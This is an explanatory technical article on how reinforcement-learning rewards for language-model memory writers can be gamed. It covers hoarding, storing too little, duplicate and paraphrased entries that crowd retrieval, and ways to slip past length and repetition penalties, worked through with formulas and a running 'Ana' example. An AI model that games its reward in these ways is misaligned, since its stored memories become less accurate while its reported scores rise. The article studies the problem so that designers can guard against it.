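# Gaming retrieval-success rewards for language model memory writes

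## How memory writes are rewarded and what the reward misses

A language model can use only what it learned in training and the text in its context window, the limited amount of input it can read at one time. It has no access to a conversation that has fallen outside that window. Developers who want an assistant to recall last month's conversation therefore add an external memory, a searchable collection of short notes that persists between sessions. In most of these systems, a model writes the notes by following fixed instructions. Since 2025, several research groups have instead trained the note-writing model with reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times, a program scores each attempt, and training makes the higher-scoring behaviour more likely.

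Nobody has a list of the correct notes for a long conversation, and *Memory-R1* (Yan, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes labeling every memory operation by hand as impractical. Questions with known answers are easier to get. Researchers have therefore rewarded the model that writes the notes when the system can find them later and use them to answer a question. This reward is a proxy for good notes, and a model can raise it without making its memory any more accurate. It can store nearly everything, write the same fact several times, word its notes to match the questions it will face, or develop private conventions with components trained alongside it.

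### The write-retrieve-answer loop

Suppose Ana tells her assistant on Monday that she has moved from Porto to Lisbon. The *memory writer*, the model under training, reads the session and edits the *store*, the collection of text notes that persists between sessions. Each note is an *entry*. The writer might add "Ana lives in Lisbon", change or delete an older entry about Porto, or leave the store as it is. Weeks later, someone asks which city Ana lives in. The *retriever* ranks the entries by relevance to the question and passes on the *top-k*, the k highest-ranked entries, where the designer has chosen k in advance. The *reader*, usually a different language model, answers from those entries. The *judge*, which may be a simple string comparison or another language model, scores the answer against a reference answer. In training, that score is the writer's reward.

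In symbols, the reward for a finished store M is

$$R(M) = \mathbb{E}_{(q,a)\sim Q}\big[\,J\big(G(q,\,T_k(q,M)),\,a\big)\,\big]$$

where Q is the source of questions q and reference answers a, T_k(q, M) is the set of entries that the retriever passes on, G is the reader, and J is the judge's score, usually 0 or 1. In practice the expectation becomes an average over a finite set of questions. The conversation itself appears nowhere in this formula. It affects the reward only through the questions and reference answers that somebody derived from it.

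The two common types of retriever are BM25 and embedding retrieval. BM25 ranks entries by the words they share with the question. Rare words count for more than common ones, each repetition of a word adds less than the last, and long entries lose some of the advantage their length gives them. Embedding retrieval compares meaning. A model converts each text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists, and the retriever picks the entries whose embeddings are closest to the question's. For the question about Ana's city, "Ana relocated to Portugal's capital" would rank low under BM25 but probably high under embedding retrieval.

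To turn scores into learning, the systems below use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). From the same starting point the writer makes several attempts, often eight, and each attempt i earns a reward r_i. The method then computes an advantage,

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma + \epsilon}$$

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in the group and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Only differences within the group matter. Two attempts with equal rewards get the same push whatever their stores contain, and a group of attempts that all score alike gives the writer nothing to learn from.

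### Three trained memory writers

For each new piece of information that a language model extracts from a conversation, Memory-R1's writer adds an entry, updates one, deletes one or does nothing. The reader's parameters stay fixed while the writer trains. The writer is rewarded when the reader's answer exactly matches the reference answer. Yan and colleagues took 152 training questions from LoCoMo, a benchmark of long conversations between fictional people. Each training example combines one turn of a conversation with a temporary store built from earlier turns and the questions linked to that turn, according to the conference version of *Memory-R1* (Yan, Yang and colleagues, 2026).

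This reward can improve how a model writes memories. In one example, a man adopts a dog called Buddy and later a second dog called Scout. The untrained writer treated the second adoption as a contradiction, deleting Buddy and adding Scout, while the trained writer merged both dogs into one correct entry. Across LoCoMo, Yan and colleagues found that replacing the trained writer with an untrained one lowered F1, which measures word overlap between answers and references, from 45.0 to 37.5.

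In *Mem-α*, Wang, Takanobu and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, to manage a memory store with a short summary that is always in view and two searchable lists, one of facts and one of dated events. The writer can insert, update and delete entries in the lists but can only rewrite the summary as a whole. BM25 retrieves the top-k entries from each list, and a frozen reader model answers the questions. The writer receives the reward for correct answers once, after processing all the text, and every edit shares that reward. A reward for well-formed commands has the same weight. Two further terms favour a compact store and operations that a second language model accepts as valid. Training raised the average score on the validation tasks from 0.389 to 0.642.

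*MemBuilder* (Shen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) instead scores the writer after every session. It also starts from Qwen3-4B, and its store has four parts: a user profile, dated events, facts and procedures. The writer can edit the profile in place. In the other parts it can add or update entries, and it can merge related events, but an update is meant to create a new entry that refers to the old one, which stays in the store. Before training, a stronger model wrote five questions and answers for each session. During training, GPT-4.1-mini answers the questions from entries found by embedding retrieval, then judges those answers. The reward is the share of correct answers, reduced by a length penalty and set to zero if the writer's output is malformed.

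All three systems reward a correct answer after retrieval. Designers have also used two more local signals, and this family as a whole goes by the name *retrieval-success reward*: any reward for a write based on its later use. One of the local signals pays for a useful entry among those retrieved. Ma, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Mem*, trace each retrieved entry back to the writing step t that produced it and give that step

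$$C_t = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} s_j\,\frac{h_j(t)}{k_j}$$

Here C_t is the credit for step t, n is the number of questions, s_j is the score on question j, k_j is the number of entries the retriever passes to the reader for that question, and h_j(t) is how many of those entries step t wrote. If the retriever passes on five entries for one of ten questions and the reader answers correctly, each entry adds 1/50 to the credit of the step that wrote it, whether or not the reader relied on that entry.

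The other local signal is a count of retrievals. Shen and colleagues count how often the retriever picks entries from each searchable part of the store, then multiply the training update for the most-used part by four. This is the mildest form of the idea because the count changes the size of the update but not the reward.

### What an accurate memory would be

*Memory accuracy* here means how far the store is true to its source, covers what matters in it and is up to date. A store can fail on any of these separately. *TRUSTMEM* (2026) checks each update for similar failures: omission, where the writer leaves something out; corruption, where it damages what was already stored; and hallucination, where it adds something the source does not contain. *MemBench* (2025) instead uses "memory accuracy" for the share of multiple-choice questions that an agent answers correctly, which is little evidence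 of whether any single entry is accurate.

An answer score reflects several steps at once. *HaluMem* (2025) treats question answering as an end-to-end test of extraction, updating, retrieval and generation, and *WorldMemArena* (2026) separates its answer metrics from a set that audits the memory store directly. This matters for training because, as Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026) note in *All-in-One Memory*, attempts with the same final-answer score may still differ substantially in how faithful and redundant their writes are.

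### Where the score and the store part company

An entry that no question asks about earns no reward, so a model loses no reward by leaving it out. In *DyadMem*, Tao, Zhong and colleagues (2026) measured how much answer accuracy can differ from the share of important facts recorded. They annotated what a memory system should record from about 51,000 sessions, then prompted 20 language models without training them on a memory reward. Kimi-K3, the most accurate at answering, got 74.9% of questions right from memories it had written, but in a separate test of note-taking it captured only 18.6% of the annotated entries. Part of that shortfall may come from how finely the annotators divided the facts, though their matching method allows for differences in detail.

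The ranking of models also changes. Gemini 3.1 Pro recorded the most complete and precise notes of the 20 models but answered only 42.4% of the questions correctly, largely because it declined to answer 42.1% of them. A writer paired with such a cautious reader would earn a low reward for comparatively good notes.

The reader may be able to answer a question without the store, either because it learned the answer in training or because the question's wording makes a guess easy. Tao and colleagues found that the retrieved entries did not support 7.9% of Kimi-K3's credited answers and 25.0% of those from GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI.

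A related problem occurs in agents that take notes as they read long documents to answer questions. Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AWM*, gave a second model only the question and the agent's finished notes. For 43 of the agent's 172 correct answers, the notes were not enough. This agent could look at the document's pages while working, which a reader who sees only retrieved entries cannot do. But a reward for the answer alone still gives the same score whether or not the notes support the answer. Adding the notes-only test to the reward lowered the share of correct answers with inadequate notes by 2.7 points compared with training on answers alone.

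Designers can check whether the reader is answering from prior knowledge by running it with an empty store. In *What Should an Agent Remember?* (2026), the reader scored 0.0% without memory and 74.7% when given only the required fact, so prior knowledge does not explain the scores in that experiment.

A false entry doesn't affect the reward if no question leads the retriever to it. It can also reach the reader and still yield the right answer. "Ana moved to Lisbon in 2019" gives the correct city even if she moved in 2024. Outdated entries are the most likely to leave the reward unchanged, because readers can compensate for them. Yan and colleagues show a prompt that instructs their reader to prefer the most recent memory when memories conflict. A writer that adds a new address without removing the old one can therefore earn full reward, as long as the retriever finds the new one. The training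 data in *Mem-α* gave the writer little incentive to correct outdated entries, because Wang and colleagues left out the category of tasks that tests whether a system revises contradicted information. They considered the existing datasets for it too artificial.

An example in *MemBuilder* shows a trained writer adding details the user never gave. The user describes making coffee with 18 grams of beans, water at 92°C, a 30-second bloom and a slow pour over three minutes. The writer trained only to imitate a stronger model recorded those steps faithfully. After reinforcement learning, the writer's entry also specified a medium-fine grind and a circular pouring motion. Shen and colleagues present the example to show that the writer trained with reinforcement learning keeps the older French-press recipe instead of erasing it, and its store is better in that respect. One example cannot establish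 that the reward caused the additions, but it shows a kind of error that a question about water temperature would not expose.

Exact matching rejects correct answers that are worded differently. Language-model judges accept paraphrases, but some are too lenient. In their evaluation prompt, Yan and colleagues tell the judge to grade generously and to count an answer as correct "as long as it touches on the same topic as the gold answer". Training their reader on this judge's score instead of exact match raised that score from 57.5 to 63.6, but it lowered F1 from 41.1 to 33.7 and made the answers longer. This result is for a trained reader, so we can only infer whether a memory writer would learn something similar.

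Outside training, such judges do fairly well. In *REMem* (2026), the judge agreed with people on 93 of 100 LoCoMo answers. It wrongly accepted five, because of incomplete lists or faulty reasoning about time, and wrongly rejected two. *EvalMem* (2026) found four disagreements in 120 answers, partly because of long answers that contained both the correct value and stale details. A store that holds both the old and the new address makes such answers more likely.

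Some reference answers are wrong. Annotators for *LazyMem* (2026) found 19 faulty reference answers among 314 LoCoMo questions. Shen and colleagues had people check 100 of the question-answer pairs used to train their writer, and eight answers were incorrect, six of them because dates were miscalculated. If that sample is typical, the reward penalises the writer for being right on about 960 of their 12,000 training questions.

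### A store with fewer true facts and a higher score

Suppose a session with Ana contains five facts that matter, and the training set includes two questions about the session, one about where Ana lives and one about when she starts her new job. The writer makes three attempts, each producing a store of five entries. Assume the retriever always finds the relevant entry and the judge makes no mistakes.

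| Fact in the session | Store A | Store B | Store C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lives in Lisbon (asked) | true | true | true |
| Starts her job on 3 June (asked) | false: "13 June" | true | true |
| Is allergic to penicillin | true | false: "no allergies" | true |
| Has a sister called Inês | true | false: "a cousin" | true |
| Has stopped eating meat | true | false: "eats meat daily" | true |
| True entries | 4 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
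| Reward | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

Store B has half as many true entries as store A but gets twice the reward. If these three attempts form a GRPO group, the mean reward is 0.83 and the standard deviation is 0.24, so A gets an advantage of about −1.41 while B and C each get +0.71. Training then makes everything in B more likely, including the false entry about penicillin, and reinforces B as strongly as the fully accurate store C.

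Luck largely determined these rewards. If all five facts were equally likely to come up, the expected rewards would be 0.8 for A, 0.4 for B and 1.0 for C, and over many sessions the writer would learn to record facts correctly. Let p_i be the probability that a question concerns fact i, and let x_i be 1 if the store holds that fact in a true and findable form and 0 otherwise. Leaving aside lucky guesses and judging errors, the expected reward is the sum of p_i x_i. A measure of accuracy would instead weight each fact by its importance, w_i. Random differences between the two sets of weights mostly average out, but a writer can learn to exploit consistent ones. If the questions are always about places and dates and never about medicines, recording an allergy incorrectly never lowers the reward.

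*Specification gaming*, also called reward hacking, means scoring well on the stated objective without achieving what it was meant to measure. For a memory writer, it means earning more reward without making the store more faithful to its source, more complete or more up to date. It requires no intent. An honest writer that produces store C and a gaming writer that produces store B earn the same reward, so their training curves look the same. Store B illustrates what the reward permits, but none of the three systems above has been shown to produce anything as bad.

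## Storing nearly everything

*Hoarding* means storing far more than the system needs because storage reduces the writer's reward little or not at all. An entry that the retriever never passes to the reader doesn't affect the reader's answers, so it doesn't affect the reward. But a missing entry can cause a wrong answer, so unless the designer penalizes storage, the reward favors storing almost anything that a question might be about.

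### Why an unneeded entry is free

*Dual-Layer Agentic Memory with Fast Write Routing and Slow Consolidation* (2026) expresses the trade-off as a reward for storing a single fact:

$$r(\text{write}) = \mathrm{EM}(W) - \mathrm{EM}(D) - \lambda_s$$

EM(W) is the exact-match score on later questions if the system writes the fact to memory, EM(D) is the score if it discards the fact, and λ_s is a penalty for storage. The reward for discarding is zero. If λ_s is zero, writing has a positive expected reward whenever the fact might help and cannot hurt. Most memory writers receive one score for a whole store instead of a reward for each fact, but the difference between EM(W) and EM(D) still determines whether one more entry raises that score.

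An extra entry can hurt by displacing an entry that the reader needed from the top-k, or by contradicting it. Let c be the share of questions whose answer is in the store, and h the chance that the retriever then finds it. The score is roughly c × h. Suppose a selective writer keeps a quarter of the facts in a session, these cover 80% of the questions, and the retriever finds the right entry 95% of the time. The score is then 0.8 × 0.95 = 0.76. A writer that keeps every fact covers all the questions, so it scores higher unless the extra entries reduce the retriever's success rate from 95% to 76% or less.

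Storing nearly everything can do more harm when k, the number of entries retrieved, is small, especially if the store holds many similar entries. A writer that saves every remark Ana makes about her new home might store that she viewed a flat in the city, finds the city hilly and complains about its trams. If k is 3, these entries may crowd out "Ana lives in Lisbon" when someone asks which city she lives in, but if k is 20, all the entries fit and the extra ones do little harm. Repeated entries crowd the top-k in the same way. An old entry saying that Ana lives in Porto is more dangerous because it matches the question as well as its replacement does. If k is 1, the reader may see only Porto, and if k is larger, the reader has to work out which entry is current.

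Fei, Kang and colleagues (2026) warn in *Hy-Memory-30B-A3B* that rewarding recall alone can favour excessive storage, and that storing everything adds overhead and interferes with retrieval. But this interference lowers the reward only if the training questions expose it.

### How much Mem-α's writer stores

*Mem-α*, by Wang and colleagues, gives the most detailed published figures on store size. It reports the length of the finished store on seven validation datasets. The table compares those lengths with the length of the source text and of the store that the same model wrote before training. All lengths are in thousands of tokens, the word fragments that language models process.

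| Dataset | Source | Store before training | Store after training | Trained store as share of source | Score before → after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD (questions on documents) | 10.6 | 3.3 | 10.1 | 95% | 0.338 → 0.786 |
| HotpotQA (questions combining documents) | 9.7 | 4.8 | 8.7 | 90% | 0.637 → 0.832 |
| PerLTQA (personal events and dialogues) | 13.1 | 9.0 | 11.2 | 85% | 0.557 → 0.659 |
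| TREC-C (labelled questions) | 3.9 | 2.3 | 4.0 | 103% | 0.416 → 0.666 |
| NLU (labelled requests) | 6.1 | 2.9 | 6.5 | 107% | 0.381 → 0.658 |
| PubMed (labelled sentences) | 16.7 | 4.4 | 12.3 | 74% | 0.281 → 0.545 |
| BookSum (book chapters) | 15.4 | 0.9 | 2.2 | 14% | 0.130 → 0.187 |

Training doubled the average store, from 3.9K to 7.9K tokens. On two datasets, the trained writer's store was longer than the text it came from. Timestamps and other added wording could explain the extra length, and so could repeated entries, but the published lengths are not enough to tell these causes apart.

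The amount the writer stores fits the incentive. Each SQuAD example has about 97 questions on some 10,600 tokens of text, or roughly one per 110 tokens, so almost any sentence may be needed for an answer. On BookSum, where the writer kept a seventh of the source, each example has a single task, to produce a summary, which is scored by the share of a reference summary's keywords that it contains.

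Hoarding is not the only explanation for the growth in stored entries. The untrained writer stored too little. In one example, a user asks for advice on noise in a condominium, and the untrained model reduces the facts to a single vague entry. Some of the growth therefore repaired a real fault, and scores rose on every dataset. On the three datasets of labelled examples, the writer was also partly following its prompt, which gives "Sample: xxx; Label: xxx" as a format for facts worth keeping. But the same prompt also includes an instruction to keep all memory updates concise. To show hoarding directly, researchers would have to count the stored entries that are not needed to answer any plausible question, and Wang and colleagues do not report this count.

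What their figures do show is how little the reward charges for length. It includes a compression term,

$$r_3 = 1 - \frac{l_m}{l_c}$$

where l_m is the length of the store and l_c the length of the source. *TRUSTMEM* uses a term of the same form. In *Mem-α* its weight is 0.05, while the share of correct answers has a weight of 1. If the store is as long as the source, halving it raises r_3 by 0.5 and the reward by 0.025. If the store is already shorter than the source, halving it gains less.

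On SQuAD, where a training example has about 95 questions, a reward of 0.025 equals a little over two correct answers. A HotpotQA training example has about 17 questions, so one correct answer adds 0.06, more than the writer could gain by shrinking a full-length store to nothing. On SQuAD, the store grew from 3.3K to 10.1K tokens during training, which lowered the writer's compression reward by 0.032, while its answer score rose by 0.448.

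Under GRPO, if eight attempts tie on everything else, the compression term alone determines which ones training reinforces, however small its weight. Such ties should be uncommon with around a hundred questions per example, but they are more likely when an example has only a few.

### Whether a near-verbatim store is a fault

A defender of the trained writer can argue that a near-verbatim store is faithful because it adds nothing false and omits little. The defender can add that disk space is cheap and that nobody knows in advance what a user will ask. Copying is hard to beat on two of the three parts of memory accuracy, truth to the source and coverage. If the designer wanted a complete record, a writer that learned to keep one has not gamed the reward.

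This defence is largely right about SQuAD, where the documents don't change and the questions could concern any sentence. But keeping a complete record doesn't require a trained writer. Wang and colleagues also tested a baseline that stores the source text unchanged, retrieves the two best-matching chunks with BM25 and passes them to a reader. It scored 0.762 on SQuAD against the trained writer's 0.786, and 0.849 on HotpotQA against 0.832. On these two datasets, the writer's selection and rewording added little to plain search over the original text. The writer's advantage was larger on NLU (0.658 against 0.508) and BookSum (0.187 against 0.042).

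Copying also leaves outdated information in the store, so a verbatim record of Ana's conversations contains her old address as well as her new one. The *Mem-α* figures don't measure how much this matters, because the data exclude tasks on contradicted information.

How much a large store adds to the reader's prompt depends on how the system uses its memory. If a retriever passes on only k short entries, the store adds little. *HiMA-Ecom* (2025) notes that a pool that only grows adds a lot in systems that put more of the memory into the prompt. Privacy is a problem even when storage is cheap. Shi, Chen and colleagues caution in *LOOK BACK TO REASON FORWARD* (2025) that a system able to store and recall information over long contexts could pose risks with private data. If Ana mentions a friend's illness in passing, a writer that stores nearly everything keeps it indefinitely, and the retriever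 may bring it up in an unrelated conversation.

Whether near-verbatim storage counts as specification gaming therefore depends on what the designer wanted. Wang and colleagues wanted compact memory, since they included a compression term in the reward and instructed the writer to be brief. They describe their stores as about 50% smaller than those of the baselines that keep the full text, but their averages work out to 27% smaller on the validation data and 38% smaller on the longer test documents. On most datasets the writer did not achieve the compactness they wanted and earned little or none of the compression reward, but this barely lowered its total reward because the compression term had a small weight. This is a mild case, because nothing suggests that the extra text made the stores less accurate.

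### Rewarding answer words in the memory

Some rewards favour longer memories more directly. Shi and colleagues train ReMemR1, an agent that reads a long document in chunks and rewrites a working memory after each one. It knows the question from the start, and it keeps its notes for one document instead of a series of sessions, so it is only a relative of the memory writers discussed so far. At each step it earns a reward for the change in recall:

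$$r_t = \mathrm{recall}(m_t) - \mathrm{recall}(m_{t-1})$$

Here recall(m_t) is the share of the reference answer's words that appear in the memory m_t. If several answers are acceptable, the best match counts.

Adding text can never lower this measure. Suppose the question is where Ana's sister was born, and the document has so far mentioned Porto, Lisbon and Madrid without settling the matter. A memory that lists all three cities contains the answer word if any of them is right, while a memory that names one city contains it only if the guess is correct. If the list includes the right city, it earns the same reward as a correct, sourced statement, despite its two wrong cities. Removing a candidate later can lower the reward but never raise it.

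This reading follows Shi and colleagues' description of the reward. Their printed formula reverses the two arguments, so it would measure the share of memory words found in the answer and favour short memories. A neighbouring formula for retrieved text has the arguments in the order described.

Two features limit the incentive. The agent's working memory has a bounded length, so a long list displaces other notes. The agent must also produce a final answer that exactly matches the correct one, which a list of cities would not do. Shi and colleagues gave the final answer a weight of 0.8 and the step-by-step rewards 0.2. When they reversed those weights in a 3-billion-parameter model, accuracy with 1,600 documents fell from 65.0% to 45.7%. They conclude that too much weight on intermediate steps distracts the agent from the final answer. Listing candidates could be part of the reason, but the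 step rewards also cover retrieval and formatting, and the published results do not include memory length at each weighting. The reward therefore permits hoarding in ReMemR1, but nobody has shown that it happened.

### Charging for length

*MemBuilder* has a much stronger length penalty than *Mem-α*. Shen and colleagues multiply the reward instead of subtracting from it:

$$r = v \cdot s \cdot (1 - 0.8\,\ell)$$

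The factor v is 1 if the output is well formed and 0 otherwise, s is the share of questions answered correctly, and ℓ is a length penalty between 0 and 1. At full penalty, the writer keeps a fifth of its reward. A writer that gets all five questions right with far too much text earns 0.2, the same as one that gets a single question right with text of normal length.

To decide what counts as too much, Shen and colleagues compare the writer with an expert model, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, on the same session. Let ρ be the number of tokens the writer stores divided by the number the expert stored. For dated events, facts and procedures,

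$$\ell = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } 0.5 \le \rho \le 1.3 \text{ or the difference is under 200 tokens} \\ \dfrac{\rho - 1.3}{\gamma_{\max} - 1.3} & \text{if } 1.3 < \rho \le \gamma_{\max} \\ \dfrac{0.5 - \rho}{0.5 - \gamma_{\min}} & \text{if } \gamma_{\min} \le \rho < 0.5 \\ 1 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where γ_min and γ_max are the ratios at which the penalty becomes total. The user profile has its own rule: growth of up to 150 tokens per session is free, and the penalty is total from 400.

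The tolerance is generous for short entries. If the expert wrote 300 tokens, the writer can store 499 without a penalty. The limit also depends on how much the expert wrote, and the prompt template for dated events includes a request for "AS MANY DETAILS AS POSSIBLE". If the expert used that template, the allowed range is set around the length of an already exhaustive record. The comparison covers only what the writer adds in one session, so the searchable parts of the store can keep growing as long as the conversations continue.

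Shen and colleagues report that response lengths stayed stable throughout training, and they take this as confirmation that the penalty prevents reward hacking through verbose outputs. Stable length is good evidence that the writer did not become more verbose, but weaker evidence that the penalty was the reason. They report no comparison run without the penalty, and the writer had already learned to imitate the expert's entries before reinforcement learning began. A writer can also game the reward without changing the length of its output, by replacing a fact that no question covers with a second copy of one that a question does cover, or by rewording an entry to resemble a likely question.

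Other designs use smaller penalties or apply them in different places. In *Mem-π*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) train a model that has no store and generates advice when an agent needs it. They subtract 0.1 × |m|/256 from the reward, where |m| is the length of the advice and 256 tokens is the maximum. The penalty is therefore at most 0.1, compared with a reward of 1 for success on the task. Removing the penalty lowered success from 43.1% to 41.9% on WebArena, a set of web-browsing tasks, and from 91.6% to 90.5% on ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks. The penalty apparently helped a little, perhaps by keeping irrelevant advice out of the agent's prompt.

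*Joint Optimization of Reasoning and Dual-Memory for Self-Learning Diagnostic Agent* (Li, Du and Guo, 2026) reports a far larger effect. Its agent, SEA, diagnoses patients and keeps up to K recent cases, which it can later condense into general rules. To prevent uncontrolled growth, Li and colleagues penalize the agent in proportion to how full its case memory is. The agent reached an accuracy of 0.92 with this penalty and 0.47 without it, while an agent trained with no memory reached 0.77. They attribute the collapse to noise and conflicting signals from unregulated memory. This would be the clearest example of harm from hoarding in a trained system, but they do not report how many cases the agent kept without the penalty, and the cap of K cases should have limited that number.

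### Storing too little

A length penalty creates the opposite incentive, to store too little. Under *Mem-α*'s compression term, an empty store earns the full compression reward. Wang and colleagues trained writers with four weights on that term, and the table gives the average score and store length for each. These averages are calculated from the individual dataset figures because several published averages do not match them, including the validation score of 0.642 at weight 0.05.

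| Compression weight | Validation score | Validation store (tokens) | Test score | Test store (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.620 | 7.9K | 0.580 | 127K |
| 0.05 (chosen) | 0.619 | 7.9K | 0.592 | 129K |
| 0.2 | 0.515 | 4.7K | 0.382 | 86K |
| 0.4 | 0.510 | 3.9K | 0.375 | 55K |

The chosen penalty weight did not change the average store size on the validation data. It halved the BookSum stores, from 4.5K to 2.2K tokens, and left those for the other datasets roughly the same size. Even with no penalty on storage, the writer kept less than a third of the BookSum text, so removing the penalty does not always lead to a full copy.

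At 0.2 the writer trimmed its stores unevenly. It still kept 9.8K tokens on SQuAD, but its store shrank from 6.5K to 0.8K on NLU and from 12.3K to 0.4K on PubMed. Among the test datasets, the store for BANKING77, which has 77 categories of banking request, fell from 133K tokens to 5K, and accuracy fell from 0.70 to 0.02. But on the test version of TREC-C, which has only six categories, accuracy rose from 0.71 to 0.81 when the store shrank from 120K tokens to 3K. A few general rules may be enough to separate six categories, in which case nearly all of the larger store was unnecessary.

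This under-storage raised the sum of the answer score and the compression term on TREC-C but lowered it on NLU. On the validation version of TREC-C, the writer trained at a compression weight of 0.2 kept 0.4K tokens and scored 0.558, while the writer trained at 0.05 kept 4.0K and scored 0.666. With the compression term weighted at 0.2, the sum is 0.74 for the small store and 0.66 for the large one. The store that answers fewer questions gets the higher sum, which is specification gaming in the opposite direction from hoarding. On NLU, the sum is 0.35 for the small store and 0.64 for the large one. The writer there lost more in answer score than it gained from compression, so the collapse looks like a failure of training instead of a successful exploit. These sums leave out the rewards for well-formed commands and valid content, which Wang and colleagues do not report by dataset.

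Designers can discourage under-storage. The band in *MemBuilder* penalises a writer for storing less than half as much as the expert, although filler text would satisfy it. *Learning What to Remember* (2026) works with a fixed memory budget and penalises storage, misses and stale entries separately, with coefficients of 1, 12 and 6. *HiMA-Ecom* uses a hard cap instead of penalties, deleting low-reward memories when the pool is full. A cap guarantees a limit on hoarding, but the reward still determines which memories are kept.

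A writer can also avoid a storage penalty by moving text to a part of memory the penalty doesn't cover. SEA penalizes recent cases but not the rules condensed from them, so the agent could move everything in its case memory into long, detailed rules without penalty.

Scoring what the text contains is harder to game. *CMI-Mem* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) estimates how much each entry conveys about the session beyond what the store already holds, and combines this with the reward for correct answers and penalties for length and duplication. An entry that repeats the store earns little reward, but a new, useless detail can still earn some. Fei and colleagues penalise growth of the store and also check whether the writer stored irrelevant text, so a short store full of trivia can also lose reward.

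## Duplicate entries and credit for being retrieved

A length limit restricts only how much a writer stores, so the writer can still use some of that space for several versions of one fact. Extra versions give the retriever more chances to find that fact, but they also take places in the top-k that other facts could have filled. Duplication raises the reward when, on the training questions, the gain from finding the duplicated fact more often outweighs the loss from missing other facts.

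### What an extra copy gains

Suppose someone asks which city Ana lives in, and the entry that records this has a 0.4 chance of reaching the top-k. If the writer stores three paraphrases of the entry and their chances are independent, the probability that at least one reaches the reader is

$$1-(1-0.4)^3 = 1-0.6^3 = 0.784$$

Real paraphrases gain less because they share names and meaning, so a question that misses one will often miss the others. Suppose the wording of half the questions about Ana's city gives each paraphrase a 0.7 chance of being retrieved, while the wording of the other half gives each a 0.1 chance. The average is still 0.4, but the probability of retrieving at least one of three paraphrases is 0.973 on the first half and 0.271 on the second, or 0.622 overall. Exact copies gain nothing because the retriever gives them identical scores, so a question that misses one misses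 them all.

The type of retriever affects how much a paraphrase helps. Under embedding retrieval, paraphrases tend to be retrieved or missed together. Under BM25, a question can match an entry containing "home" but miss one containing "lives". The incentive to write duplicates should therefore be stronger when training uses BM25, as in *Mem-α*, than when it uses embedding retrieval, as in *MemBuilder*.

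### What the copies displace

Suppose someone asks how far Ana lives from her new office. The reader needs two facts, her home city and her employer's location. The similarities below are invented for illustration.

| Entry | Similarity to the question |
|---|---|
| Ana lives in Lisbon | 0.82 |
| Ana's home is in Lisbon | 0.80 |
| Lisbon is where Ana lives now | 0.79 |
| Ana's employer has its office in Setúbal | 0.71 |

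If k is 3, the three versions of the first fact fill the top-k, and the reader never sees the entry about Setúbal. If each fact had only one version, the reader would have seen both, with one place left over.

Let p be the share of rewarded questions that concern only the copied fact, g the gain in success on those questions, and d the loss on all the others. Duplication pays when pg > (1 − p)d, which means when

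$$p > \frac{d}{g+d}$$

With the correlated paraphrases above, g is 0.22. If the copies reduce the reward on other questions by an average of d = 0.1, duplication increases the overall reward once more than 31% of the questions concern the copied fact. If k is large enough to reduce d to 0.02, the threshold falls to about 8%.

Duplication therefore raises the reward most when the questions concentrate on a few facts and k is large. In *Mem-α*, each SQuAD example has almost a hundred questions, so copies of any one fact don't help much. *MemBuilder* uses five questions per session, so each is worth a fifth of the score. Its writer isn't given those questions in advance, but over thousands of sessions it could learn which kinds of fact they usually concern.

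Some rewards give more credit for duplicate entries even when the duplicates don't change the answer. Under *Fine-Mem*'s credit rule, if the retriever passes on five entries and the reader answers correctly, a step that wrote one of them gets a fifth of the credit for that question. A step that wrote three of them gets three fifths, even if the three are identical.

Copies crowd out other entries in practice. *MemX* (2026) describes a memory system tested on up to 1,014 records, many of them near-identical because they came from templates. Without a duplicate filter, the top five results for questions about procedures were all variants of one topic. The system had no trained writer, so the result shows the harm from duplication but not that a reward causes it.

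Researchers could test whether training increases duplication by using a measurement from *MemCoRe* (2026). The paper takes 5,882 notes that an existing memory system wrote about ten conversations and counts the pairs whose embeddings are more similar than a set threshold, first in the whole store and then within the top 20 entries for each question. If both counts were higher for the trained writer than for the untrained one on the same conversations, that would be direct evidence of an increase. No published result for the trained writers discussed so far makes this comparison.

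### Penalties for repeated text

In *CMI-Mem*, Wang and colleagues penalise repeated entries in two ways. The first penalty, with a weight of 0.3, lowers the reward in proportion to how often the writer adds the same content within one session. The second, with a weight of 0.5, applies when an entry exactly or nearly matches one from another session. They say the penalties "prevent the policy from exploiting repetitive memory patterns".

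That reason shows that the designers took the incentive seriously, but it is weak evidence that a writer ever acted on it, because they give no example. Their ablations vary other parts of the reward, and their table of store sizes gives the number of entries and characters but not the number of repeats.

Matching near-verbatim text also misses paraphrases, which improve the odds of retrieval in a way that exact copies don't. "Ana lives in Lisbon" and "Lisbon has been her home since the spring" share almost no words, so a check for repeated wording would pass both. A writer under this penalty would therefore do best to reword its copies. *CMI-Mem*'s reward for new information should discourage some of this, since it compares embeddings instead of words, but it makes up only 30% of the main reward.

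A filter that compares both embeddings and keywords is harder to evade. *Mnemosyne* (2025), a memory system for small devices, scores the redundancy of two conversation summaries from their embeddings and the share of keywords they have in common. When a new conversation repeats one already stored in two versions, the system discards the more recent of the two, so it keeps only the earliest and the latest.

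### Choosing varied entries and merging similar ones

Instead of penalising the writer, designers can change how the retriever fills the top-k. The standard method is maximal marginal relevance, which picks entries one at a time and marks down any candidate that resembles an entry already chosen. At each step it picks the candidate m with the highest value of

$$\lambda\,\mathrm{sim}(m,q) - (1-\lambda)\max_{m'\in S}\mathrm{sim}(m,m')$$

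where q is the question, S is the set of entries chosen so far, sim is a similarity score, and λ sets the balance between relevance and variety. Take the four entries in the table, with λ = 0.5. The retriever first picks "Ana lives in Lisbon". If the copies have a similarity of 0.95 to that entry, the better of the two remaining copies scores 0.40 − 0.475 = −0.075. If the entry about Setúbal has a similarity of 0.50 to it, that entry scores 0.355 − 0.25 = 0.105 and takes the second place.

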